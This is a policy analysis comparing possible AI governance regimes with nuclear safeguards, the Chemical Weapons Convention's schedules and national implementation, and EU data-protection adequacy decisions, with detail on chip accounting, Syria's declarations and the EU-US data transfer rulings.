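Researchers disagree about how much of this system could work for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most of the analyses also stress the model's limits. They point out that software is hard to monitor, private companies lead the research, the technology changes faster than institutions, and governments do not agree on the danger the way they did after the bombing of Hiroshima.

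Supporters can point out that the division of work in INFCIRC/153 does not depend on anything nuclear. AI regulators could keep their own laws and records while international inspectors checked samples of their results. To protect secrets, the agreement also limits inspectors to asking for the minimum information they need, and a state can require them to study sensitive designs on its own premises instead of sending the documents abroad. AI inspectors could likewise examine a model on site without taking away its weights.

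The record of treaties without inspections also supports some form of verification. Wasil and colleagues contrast the IAEA with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union joined that convention but secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. Inspections might not have found it, and the IAEA has missed secret work too. An opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear programme in 2002, but IAEA inspectors gave other governments a way to investigate the claim.

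Advanced chips are the most promising candidate for AI's equivalent of plutonium. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues argue that chips, unlike data or algorithms, are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Baker, also cited in the review, thinks verification could become as manageable as it has been for nuclear arms control if it focused on hardware and governments prepared the methods in advance.

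Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium in a reprocessing plant, because inspectors can count them one by one, as they count sealed fuel assemblies at a reactor. Errors would come from smuggling, false records and chips that owners reported as scrapped, not from a 1% measurement error. But if a country had a million advanced chips and inspectors could not locate 1% of them, the missing 10,000 could fill ten data centres of the size that Trager and colleagues would license. Chips also give off no radiation, as Sastry and colleagues note, so a hidden data centre would be harder to detect by its contents than a store of nuclear material.

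Inspectors also can learn little from a count about what the chips are doing. The same hardware can forecast the weather, run a chatbot or train a dangerous model. Inspectors would need to examine records of how owners used the chips, which would reveal far more about a company's business than a count would.

The AI equivalent of a significant quantity would also keep shrinking. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and engineering that change slowly, and the IAEA has used much the same figures since the 1970s. But the number of chips needed to train a model of a given capability falls as training methods improve, so a fixed allowance for missing chips would become outdated, just as a compute threshold does.

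Model weights are a worse fit because they can be copied. A material balance works because removing plutonium from a place reduces the amount left there. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer still has the original, and the balance shows nothing missing. A state also needs weeks or months to turn nuclear material into weapon components, but anyone with suitable hardware can run stolen weights almost immediately, so a monthly check would come far too late. Safeguards for weights would have to prevent theft, whereas nuclear safeguards aim to detect and deter diversion.

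These differences are a reason to borrow only parts of the nuclear system. Counting large groups of chips and looking for undeclared data centres are similar to what nuclear inspectors already do. Judging whether a model is dangerous is a different kind of task, because inspectors have no physical quantity to measure and the tests are still changing. Hatz argues that the analogy is useful even where a nuclear policy would not work for AI, because we can learn from why it would fail.

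The political obstacles may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They consider a similar AI agreement unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would be.

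Any treaty between the United States and China might therefore look less like the NPT than like the START agreements, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. Each side inspected the other, and a joint commission settled disputes by consensus. Neither country had to adopt the other's domestic rules or trust an international agency. But either side could end the inspections. Russia halted them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the last of the treaties in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

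Governments may also fear that an enemy will use inspectors' lists of important sites to choose targets. Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 to keep information about Iran's nuclear programme confidential, after the United States offered up to $20 million for such information. The same fear could arise over data centres. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which rival powers would deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to attack critical AI infrastructure. A government that took this threat seriously would have good reason to hide its largest data centres from inspectors.

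## Does national implementation leave gaps? The Chemical Weapons Convention

Unlike the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the great powers no special status. It entered into force in 1997 and forbids all 193 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons. The treaty combines a shared outcome with uniform technical requirements. It bans chemicals according to their intended use, and its inspection rules use lists of chemicals and weight thresholds that are the same in every country. Each party must write the ban and the inspection rules into its own law. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects chemical plants and keeps track of those laws.

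### A broad ban and a list

The treaty text published by the OPCW defines toxic chemicals as all chemicals that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through their action on life processes, "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. For example, a waterworks can legally hold chlorine to treat water, but chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon.

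This wording covers poisons that the negotiators never considered. In February 2026, five European governments announced that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Epibatidine is not on any of the treaty's lists, but the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) explained that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon.

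But inspectors cannot use a ban based on intentions to decide which of the world's chemical plants to visit, so the treaty has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and a Verification Annex. The annex sets the amounts above which a state must declare a plant and the OPCW may routinely inspect it.

| Group | Example | Declaration above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
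| Schedule 1: few peaceful uses | Sarin, VX, ricin | 100 g in a medical or research laboratory | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2A: toxic chemicals with limited commercial use | PFIB, a toxic industrial by-product | 100 kg (1 kg for the incapacitating agent BZ) | 1 tonne (10 kg for BZ) |
| Schedule 2B: precursors with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
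| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents and pesticides | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A state may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for all permitted purposes together.

### One plant's year

Thiodiglycol is used in some inks and dyes, and it is one chemical step away from mustard gas. Suppose a plant made 12 tonnes of it in 2025. The company reports this to its government, which must pass the figure to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year, by 31 March 2026. The government must also send a forecast for Schedule 2 chemicals at least 60 days before each year begins, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

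Because 12 tonnes is above the inspection threshold, the OPCW can send a team with as little as 48 hours' notice. The inspectors have up to 96 hours on site. They compare the plant's records with the declaration, look for signs that anyone has diverted the thiodiglycol, and check that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. After the first visit, the state and the OPCW usually agree on detailed arrangements for later ones.

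If the plant had made nine tonnes, its government would still have had to declare it, but the OPCW could not have inspected it routinely. The threshold applies to each plant, so a company with three plants on one site could make 27 tonnes a year without a routine inspection. This gap comes from the uniform rule and exists in every country. A compute threshold for AI would leave a similar gap if developers could divide a project into several smaller training runs.

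The rules also make scrutiny very uneven. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals, a state does not have to accept more inspections a year than three plus 5% of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites would receive at most eight inspections a year, so an average site would wait at least 12.5 years between visits. With 1,000 sites, the wait would be at least 50 years.

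In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries. It planned 210 for 2026 but warned that insecurity, travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent some of them. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supported the OPCW's plan to restore the number to 241 in 2027. An AI inspectorate with identical rules for everyone would still need enough money and staff to apply them.

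### The laws each state must write

Article VII of the convention requires each state to ban people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, and to make violations a crime. The criminal law must also cover the state's citizens abroad. Each state must set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW and other parties, and must report the measures it has taken. Each state decides for itself which ministry is responsible, how to license companies and how severely to punish offenders.

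States have used this freedom in different ways. China coordinates implementation through a joint meeting of ministries. India passed a dedicated law, which also applies to the foreign branches and subsidiaries of Indian companies. Indian Kanoon's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000) shows that most of that law took effect only in July 2005, eight years after the convention did.

Many countries have still not passed all the laws the convention requires. Since 2013 the OPCW has compared national laws with a minimum list of "initial measures", which even a state without a chemical industry needs. The *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) found that 130 of the 193 parties had all of these measures on 31 July 2025. Another 36 had some of them, and 27 either had no such law or had not reported one. The number with all the measures had risen from 107 in 2013.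 At that rate, the other 63 states would need about 33 more years.

| Measure | States reporting it in full |
|---|---|
| Ban on chemical weapons | 153 |
| Criminal penalties for breaking the ban | 150 |
| Definition of a toxic chemical | 143 |
| Reporting of trade in Schedule 2 chemicals | 133 |
| Criminal law that covers citizens abroad | 132 |
| Access for inspectors | 118 |
| Licensing of Schedule 1 production | 114 |

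Only states with declarable industrial facilities need the last two measures, and many of the states that lack these measures have no such facilities to license or inspect. Among the measures that every state needs, the most common gaps are in criminal laws that cover citizens abroad and in rules for reporting trade. Without those criminal laws, a citizen could help make chemical weapons in a country that doesn't ban them and face no charges at home. Without the reporting rules, a smuggler could ship precursors through a country that keeps no records of them.

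The lack of a criminal law can matter even in a rich country. Japan did not ban the production and possession of sarin until April 1995, a month after the Aum Shinrikyo cult released it on the Tokyo subway.

National discretion explains only part of this record. The countries without complete laws include 27 of the 52 parties in Africa and 15 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. According to the OPCW, the causes include competing priorities, elections, staff turnover and a shortage of people who can draft the legislation. Of the 27 states without a reported law, 25 had told the OPCW they had a draft. Most of these governments do not seem to be using their discretion to avoid the treaty. They might have moved faster with a ready-made law that needed few changes, although their parliaments would still have had to find time for it.

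The figures also have to be read with care because states report on themselves, and only nine of those 27 replied to the OPCW's request for an update in 2025. A complete set of laws is weak evidence of how a government behaves. Sudan has one but faces allegations that chemical weapons have been used in its civil war. The United States also has one, but its law contains two exceptions that conflict with the purpose of the inspections.

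### The American exceptions

The United States ratified the convention in April 1997, passed its implementing act in October 1998 and received its first industry inspections only in 2000. The act lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the country if the inspection may threaten national security interests. It also prohibits sending inspectors' samples to a laboratory abroad.

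The more serious exception is the refusal power in the American law, which lets the president keep inspectors out altogether. Under the convention, any party that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors can arrive at short notice and that the inspected state has no right to refuse. The state can protect secrets by covering equipment or negotiating which rooms inspectors enter, but it must let them try to resolve the suspicion.

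There is no public record of a president using this power, so it may never have stopped an inspection. Its supporters could argue that any government would refuse to show foreigners its most sensitive military sites, whatever its law said. But writing a right to refuse into law gives other governments a precedent, and arms control experts warned from the start that some would copy it.

The ban on exporting samples does less harm during routine visits than it would in a serious dispute. Inspectors can analyse samples on site, and the OPCW has approved some laboratories in the United States. The OPCW sends samples to at least two approved laboratories so that no single one decides the result, but in a dispute other governments would have little reason to trust a finding that cleared the United States if every laboratory was American.

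The convention prohibits reservations (formal statements that a state will not accept part of a treaty) to its articles, but the United States achieved much the same result through the two exceptions in its domestic law. More detailed drafting would probably not have prevented this, because the treaty already had a clear rule and Congress legislated around it. The same could happen to a uniform AI requirement if a state with frontier developers made its own exceptions, unless other states were willing to withhold something valuable in response.

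### What counts as a low concentration

The Verification Annex left another gap. It generally exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical, but left the parties to agree later on what counted as low. Until they did, each state set its own limit.

Suppose a plant processes 1,000 tonnes a year of a mixture that is 5% PFIB. The mixture contains 50 tonnes of PFIB, or 50 times the one-tonne inspection threshold. A state that exempted mixtures with up to 10% PFIB would not declare the plant, whereas a state with a 1% limit would, though both would say they were applying the same threshold.

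In 2000 the parties agreed on a 30% limit for Schedule 2B and Schedule 3 chemicals. They did not settle the limits for Schedule 2A until 2009, twelve years after the treaty entered into force. Much of the argument was about PFIB, which forms as an unwanted by-product when companies make fluoropolymers, the plastics in non-stick coatings. Mixtures with up to 1% of a Schedule 2A chemical are now exempt, and those with between 1% and 10% are exempt if the plant's yearly total stays below the inspection threshold. Under these guidelines, any state with a plant like the one in the example should declare it.

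This failure did come from national discretion, though nobody had intended states to have it for so long. Better drafting could have prevented it, for instance by setting a temporary limit until the parties agreed on another. AI compute thresholds could leave a similar gap, because it is not settled which computation counts towards them.

### Adding the new nerve agents

On 4 March 2018, attackers poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The Soviet Union had developed these agents in secret, and they were not on the convention's schedules. The attack was still illegal under the convention's general ban, but states had no specific duty to declare a facility as a Schedule 1 facility for making them.

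The parties can change the schedules without ratifying a new treaty. They approved two sets of additions to Schedule 1 on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect for every party on 7 June 2020, which was 27 months after the attack. About six of those months were a waiting period that the treaty requires after the OPCW notifies states of a change.

Changing national law took much longer. By July 2025, more than five years after the changes took effect, only 82 of the 193 parties had applied them in national law, according to the OPCW. Another 12 were working on it. The remaining 99 had either not done so or not told the OPCW that they had. They included all the states with no chemical weapons law to amend.

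Part of the delay depends on how a country's law refers to the schedules. Some laws refer directly to the treaty's list, so a change can take effect automatically. Others copy the list into a statute, a regulation or a national register of controlled goods, which the country then has to amend. States chose their own methods, and copying the list can leave a chemical under international control but outside national controls for years.

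This gap is the easiest to close. An AI treaty could require national laws to refer to the current version of an international list of tests or dangerous capabilities, so that each update would apply everywhere on the same day. Some states' constitutions may not allow a foreign body to change criminal law this way, but those states could use a fast regulatory procedure instead. Even then, 27 months would be too slow for AI, because new models quickly make old tests outdated.

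### Syria's declarations

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, the Associated Press (2026) reported. According to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026), the OPCW had verified the destruction of the declared stockpile by 2014, but President Bashar al-Assad continued to use chemical weapons. His forces attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017.

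The OPCW never managed to confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. Its experts identified 26 issues with the declaration, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared. Only seven had been settled by March 2026, more than a year after rebels overthrew Assad. By then the OPCW thought that over 100 locations might have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme, and it had visited 20 of them in the previous 12 months.

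In May 2026, inspectors found firm evidence that Syria's 2013 declaration was incomplete. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany) describes more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing them, and calls the declaration "a deliberate fraud". Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. By then, the new government had helped arrange 32 OPCW visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026).

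Bad faith is the best explanation for Syria's false declaration. Syria also lacked a complete chemical weapons law, but a better one would hardly have stopped a government that was itself running the programme. The declaration rules were the same for Syria as for every other member state. These rules helped inspectors list exactly what was inconsistent in Syria's account years before they could prove what was missing.

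Cooperation has not solved every problem. In January 2026, inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. They had asked Syria to leave the cylinders in place, but found them gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them in December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard, and they opened an investigation. This could have been concealment or confusion within a new government that says it lacks the money and expertise to clear up its predecessor's programme.

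### The inspection nobody requests

Challenge inspections were the treaty's main means of dealing with a state that hides weapons, but no party had requested one by 2024, 27 years after the convention entered into force. The rules favour the accuser, because a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

Governments have reason to hesitate before requesting an inspection. A request can expose what their spies know, and the accused state may retaliate with its own. If inspectors arrive after the evidence has gone, the accused state can say that the inspection cleared it. In Syria, the parties relied instead on special missions and decisions that applied only to that country, including a 2018 decision that allowed the OPCW to identify who had carried out attacks there.

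The OPCW's own staff cannot fill the gap. In March 2026, the director-general told the Executive Council that, on the allegations about Sudan, the secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative". Better drafting could have let the staff start an inspection when the evidence passed an agreed standard, so that no government had to take the diplomatic risk of making the accusation. Assad's government could still have lied, blocked the roads or cited the danger of the war, but it would have had to obstruct inspectors openly instead of leaving them to argue for years about paperwork.

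An AI treaty that depended on one government accusing another would probably have the same weakness. States that buy chips or models from the suspected country would have even more to lose by making a request.

### AI companies outside the system

Chemists now use AI to plan how to make molecules and predict how toxic they will be. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which an expert advisory group completed in March, warns that the same tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design a chemical weapon. It describes a study in which researchers altered a commercial drug-discovery model so that it generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, including some that resembled known chemical weapons. The model only predicted the molecules' toxicity, and someone would still have had to find a way to make them.

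Automated laboratories could make that step easier. Some already let customers run experiments over the internet, so a person might design a molecule with AI and order its synthesis without handling the ingredients. The OPCW group concluded that authorities that monitor only purchases of chemicals and equipment may have incomplete information.

The group made 16 recommendations, many of them about how the OPCW could use AI itself, for example to find inconsistencies in declarations. It recommended that the OPCW keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis and "attempt to raise awareness" of the risks. The group also discussed stronger safeguards, such as checking users' identities, blocking requests for prohibited chemicals and testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, but the OPCW can only encourage companies to adopt them.

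Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, points out that the OPCW cannot make an AI company submit its safety evaluations for outside review, disclose its red-teaming results or consult the organisation before releasing a model. Anthropic has advertised for a chemical weapons specialist to design such evaluations, but that person would answer to the company. Sofi wants the law to require developers to give these results to an outside body with the expertise to judge them.

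The convention's inspection rules are based on the tonnes of chemicals at plants, so they do not apply to AI models, which produce none. Its general ban is broader. It forbids states to help anyone "in any way" to make chemical weapons, and Article VII requires them to impose the same prohibition on people and companies. A government could cite this duty as grounds for requiring AI developers to block such help. But the treaty does not specify what safeguards a developer needs, and a criminal law aimed at people who knowingly assist a weapons programme would probably not cover a company that merely had poor filters.

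Changing the treaty to include AI companies would be difficult, because a single party can block a formal amendment by voting against it. The quicker procedure used to update the schedules is limited to technical and administrative changes. The few states that host frontier developers could act faster by passing similar laws that require those developers to share chemical weapons evaluations with the OPCW. These states would not need to wait for others, and the OPCW would gain information without needing new powers over companies.

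The OPCW would need more AI specialists to use those results, and its advisers have already recommended hiring data scientists and software engineers. It would also have to protect the results, since a detailed account of how a model helps someone make a nerve agent would be valuable to an attacker. The OPCW reported in March 2026 that it had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since October, as well as an advanced malware campaign.

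## Can states with different rules accept each other's as equivalent? Data protection adequacy

States that cannot agree on common rules, such as the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, can still use equivalence, in which one state finds that another's different rules protect people as well as its own. The EU has done this with personal data since 2000. Under Article 45 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, companies may send personal data freely to a country whose data protection the European Commission has found adequate. The Commission has approved countries as different as Japan and Uruguay, but the EU's highest court has twice struck down its approval of the United States.

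### From assessment to annulment

The European Commission starts by examining a country's laws and how its authorities apply them. It looks at what companies may do with personal data, when police and intelligence agencies can obtain it, and whether an independent regulator enforces the rules. The Commission then proposes a decision and asks for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, according to the Commission's *Adequacy decisions*. Representatives of the member states must approve the proposal before the Commission can adopt it. Companies can then send data to that country as if it were part of the EU.

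The Commission must monitor the country and review the decision at least every four years. According to *Article 45 transfers on the basis of an adequacy decision*, a guide to the GDPR, the Commission must repeal, amend or suspend the decision if protection is no longer adequate, though not retroactively. People can complain to their national authority, which must investigate even though it cannot overrule the Commission. The complaint can then go through a national court to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the only court that can annul the decision.

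By late 2026 the EU recognised data protection as adequate in 16 countries and territories, and at the European Patent Organisation. Reed Smith's *11 retain EU data transfer adequacy* lists the eleven that were recognised before the GDPR, including Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and Switzerland. Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, the United States and Brazil followed. Most adequacy decisions have no expiry date.

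The Commission has been slow to review its adequacy decisions. It reported on Japan a little over four years after approving it, and on South Korea after more than four and a half. It published its first review of the 11 older decisions in January 2024, nearly six years after the GDPR took effect, and kept them all. It has never ended a country's adequacy status on its own initiative.

### Different means, the same protection

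The main test comes from a complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, in June 2013. Edward Snowden had just revealed how American intelligence agencies collected data from internet companies. Schrems asked the Irish data protection authority, which supervised Facebook, to stop the company sending his data to the United States. The authority refused because the Commission had already found American protection adequate.

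The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Case C-362/14* (2015) that a foreign country must "in fact" ensure protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not identical. The country may use different means, but they must "prove, in practice, effective". The Commission therefore has to examine both what the foreign rules require and how the country enforces them. Because conditions change, it must also check its finding of equivalence periodically, and again whenever evidence casts doubt on it.

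The EU's adequacy test is close to a shared outcome with proof of results. A country can rely on one privacy law or several, and on a regulator or a court, if people end up as well protected as they are in the EU. FATF also distinguishes laws from their effectiveness and grades each separately, but the EU's test has no scores. The Commission compares the country's protections with EU law as a whole and explains its conclusion in writing, and judges decide whether the explanation is good enough.

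Under the first American arrangement, companies certified their own compliance with a set of privacy principles. The Court held that self-certification can meet the test, but that it is reliable only if somebody can detect and punish companies that break the rules. The Commission itself reported in 2013 that a significant number of certified companies did not fully comply.

### Three arrangements with the United States

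| Arrangement | In force | Ruling | What the court found missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | July 2000 to October 2015 | Court of Justice, first Schrems judgment | A finding that US law limited official access to the data and gave people a legal remedy |
| Privacy Shield | July 2016 to July 2020 | Court of Justice, second Schrems judgment | Proportionate limits on surveillance, and an independent complaints body with binding powers |
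| Data Privacy Framework | Since July 2023 | General Court, Latombe judgment, September 2025 | Nothing; an appeal is pending |

Safe Harbour bound only the companies that joined it. American authorities did not have to follow its principles, and companies had to ignore them whenever they conflicted with national security or law enforcement requirements. The Court annulled the decision because the Commission had examined the scheme without finding that American law as a whole protected the data. It did not decide whether the principles were good enough.

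The Commission tried to fill this gap with Privacy Shield, which included an ombudsperson to handle complaints about surveillance. This time the Commission assessed the right outcomes, but the Court of Justice disagreed with its conclusion and invalidated the decision. According to the Court's press release, *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020), some surveillance programmes had no stated limits on their use against foreigners, who could not enforce their rights against the US authorities in court. The Court also found no adequate guarantee that the ombudsperson was independent or could make decisions binding on the intelligence services.

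President Biden responded in October 2022 with an executive order that limited surveillance and led to a Data Protection Review Court. The court is part of the executive branch, not the judiciary. The Commission approved the new Data Privacy Framework in July 2023, and Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it.

The General Court rejected the whole challenge on 3 September 2025. It accepted that a body outside the judiciary could protect people effectively, which is perhaps the clearest case of an EU court accepting a different means to the same end. Chambers' *EU General Court upholds the EU-US Data Privacy Framework* lists the safeguards the General Court relied on: the review court's judges serve fixed terms, the government can remove them only for specified reasons, and neither the attorney general nor the intelligence agencies may interfere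 in their daily work.

The judgment's weakness is that the General Court assessed the facts as they stood in 2023, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026) points out. One safeguard was an independent privacy board that monitors the review court. But Biometric Update's *Trump's firing of FTC members puts US-EU data transfers at risks* reports that the White House had pushed out the board's Democratic members in January 2025. The first Schrems judgment had required courts to take account of events after the Commission's decision.

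Latombe appealed in October 2025 on four grounds, summarised in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025). He disputes that the review court's judges are sufficiently protected, and argues that a court must be established by a proper law. He also objects that American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from an independent body, and that the president can secretly change the permitted purposes of that collection. Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that the Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

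In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make under the Framework, and the EU's decision relied on the FTC's independence. In a letter titled *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), EDPB chair Talus asked the European Commission to assess whether the ruling affects the Framework. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), by Schrems's campaign group noyb, counts 259 places where the EU's decision relies on the FTC and calls for an orderly withdrawal.

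Officials on both sides play down the ruling. Alex Greenstein, who directs the Framework at the US Department of Commerce, told a conference in November that the FTC could still enforce companies' commitments and that most complaints never reach that stage. The Commission's Louisa Klingvall said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the Framework, not government access to data. IAPP's *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress* (2026), an opinion piece, rejects the claim that the FTC's loss of independence also undoes the review court.

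Greenstein's reply shows that the FTC still has powers, but not that it would use them against a company the president wanted to protect. EU law treats an independent regulator as a key element of adequate protection, and the ombudsperson failed partly because the role lacked independence. But the Court's test depends on what works in practice, and the Framework has arbitration and other steps before a complaint reaches the FTC. The Commission was still assessing the matter in November, and Schrems was preparing a third challenge.

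### Britain, Japan and Brazil

Britain started with almost the same rules as the EU, so the question has been how far it can move away from them. The first adequacy decisions for Britain, in June 2021, had a four-year limit. According to Lewis Silkin's *EU Santa delivers expected, but still welcome, gift of adequacy this Christmas* (2025), the Commission extended them in June 2025 to allow for Britain's new Data (Use and Access) Act and renewed them that December. The new decisions last until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years, according to CADE Project's *Commission renews data adequacy decisions enabling personal data flows*.

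Britain's adequacy status has an expiry date and lapses unless the Commission renews it, whereas South Korea's continues unless the Commission or the Court ends it. An expiry date would be the safer default for AI too, but with a much shorter term than Britain's six years.

Japan was a harder test because its privacy law had developed separately. That law did not, for example, treat information about a person's sexual orientation or trade union membership as sensitive. Japan kept its general law, and its regulator closed only the gaps that mattered to the EU by issuing binding supplementary rules for data from Europe. The Commission found Japan's data protection adequate in 2019.

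The Commission's latest country decision, for Brazil, came in January 2026. Brazil has its own legal system and constitutional courts, but its data protection law largely follows the GDPR's model, so the finding is less remarkable than it may seem. The EU and Brazil recognised each other's data protection rules, creating an area of free data flows with 670 million consumers, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. The prospect of recognition gives governments a reason to copy the EU's rules, so equivalence can lead to some uniformity even though it is meant to let states keep different rules.

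Stevens & Bolton also note that Britain does not recognise Brazil's data protection rules as adequate. The EU, however, recognises both countries' rules. Ten states would need 90 findings to recognise one another in this way, because each would have to judge the other nine. A common body that certified whole regulatory systems would need to make only ten.

### One regulation, many regulators

The EU compares foreign countries with a single legal text, but its own members enforce that text very differently. Some differences are deliberate. The GDPR lets each country choose an age between 13 and 16 at which children can consent to online services using their data. Most of the differences come from the national authorities, which decide what to investigate, how quickly and how hard to punish. The Commission's 2024 review of the GDPR gave these totals for fines since 2018:

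| Country | Total fines |
|---|---|
| Ireland | €2.8 billion |
| Luxembourg | €746 million |
| Italy | €197 million |
| France | €131 million |
| Lithuania | €435,000 |
| Estonia | €201,000 |

These figures are a poor measure of which authority is strictest. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and a single penalty against Amazon accounts for nearly all of Luxembourg's total. Estonia's legal system does not allow its authority to impose fines in the ordinary way. A fair comparison would require similar companies to commit similar violations in each country, which rarely happens.

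The Irish disputes come closer, because several regulators judged the same company on the same evidence. When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main European base leads the case and sends a draft decision to the others. If any object and the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute with a ruling that binds the lead authority.

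| Irish case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook advertising, January 2023 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook data transfers, May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

The final fines in the first two cases were at least four times the highest amount Ireland had proposed. In the advertising case, part of the increase came from violations that Ireland had not found. The third case concerned Facebook's transfers to the United States after the second Schrems judgment. Ireland proposed to stop the transfers and argued that adding a fine would be disproportionate, but the EDPB ordered one. Both Ireland and its critics were applying the GDPR, whose only fixed figure for such a violation is a maximum of 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

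Critics accuse Ireland of going easy on companies that bring it jobs and tax revenue. The Irish authority can reply that it handles the largest and most complicated cases and has imposed most of the EU's data protection fines by value. It has also become tougher. In May 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million, largely because the company had not shown that European users' data had essentially the same protection as in the EU when staff in China accessed it.

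Staffing does not match the workload very well. In 2020, Ireland's authority had about 145 staff to supervise Facebook, Google, Apple and many others, while Germany's federal and state authorities had about 1,000 between them. In the Commission's review, the average time to close a complaint ranged from about one month in Denmark to 12 months elsewhere. Ireland's average was three months, but its biggest cases took years. Schrems's group filed the Facebook advertising complaint in May 2018, on the GDPR's first day. Ireland's draft decision came more than three years after the filing, and the final decision more than four and a half years after it.

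The EU passed a law in November 2025 to speed up cross-border cases. From April 2027, the lead authority will usually have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more months for complex cases. Simpler cases should take 12 months. The law also sets common requirements for complaints and gives both sides clearer rights to be heard. It does not set staffing levels or the size of fines. If these deadlines had applied in 2018, they would have required the Facebook draft about a year earlier, but would not have made it stricter.

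A uniform text therefore left national regulators with wide discretion, and the EDPB's power to overrule them affected the fines more than the wording did. An AI agreement with one detailed protocol would probably need a similar power, or the state that hosts most developers would in effect decide what the protocol means. The EU avoided this problem for frontier models by having its central AI Office supervise them.

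### Who judges, and what happens when a decision falls

Adequacy is one-sided because the EU writes the standard, judges whether other countries meet it, and gives its own court the final decision. The EU also examines other countries' surveillance, although its treaties leave national security to its member states. The Irish cases make this one-sidedness harder to defend, because the EU assesses whether foreign enforcement works in practice while its own regulators disagree about what proper enforcement requires.

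Defenders reply that the EU is only setting conditions for sending its residents' data abroad. Other countries can refuse, negotiate or set conditions of their own, as Japan did when it recognised the EU in return. This works reasonably well between partners with similar bargaining power. A small country that depends on European customers has less choice, and would have even less if access to the best AI models were at stake.

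A worse problem is that the Commission can be too lenient towards a country it needs. In November 2013 it concluded that Safe Harbour, as it then worked, "cannot be maintained", but also that revoking it would harm European and American companies. It opened talks with Washington and left the decision in place until the Court annulled it nearly two years later. The Commission may be doing the same again. IAPP's *EDPB requests review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework following Trump v. Slaughter* reports that the responsible commissioner had not publicly raised concerns before the American ruling. TACD (2026), a coalition of consumer groups, has since urged the Commission to revoke the Framework's adequacy decision if it finds that American oversight is not independent enough.

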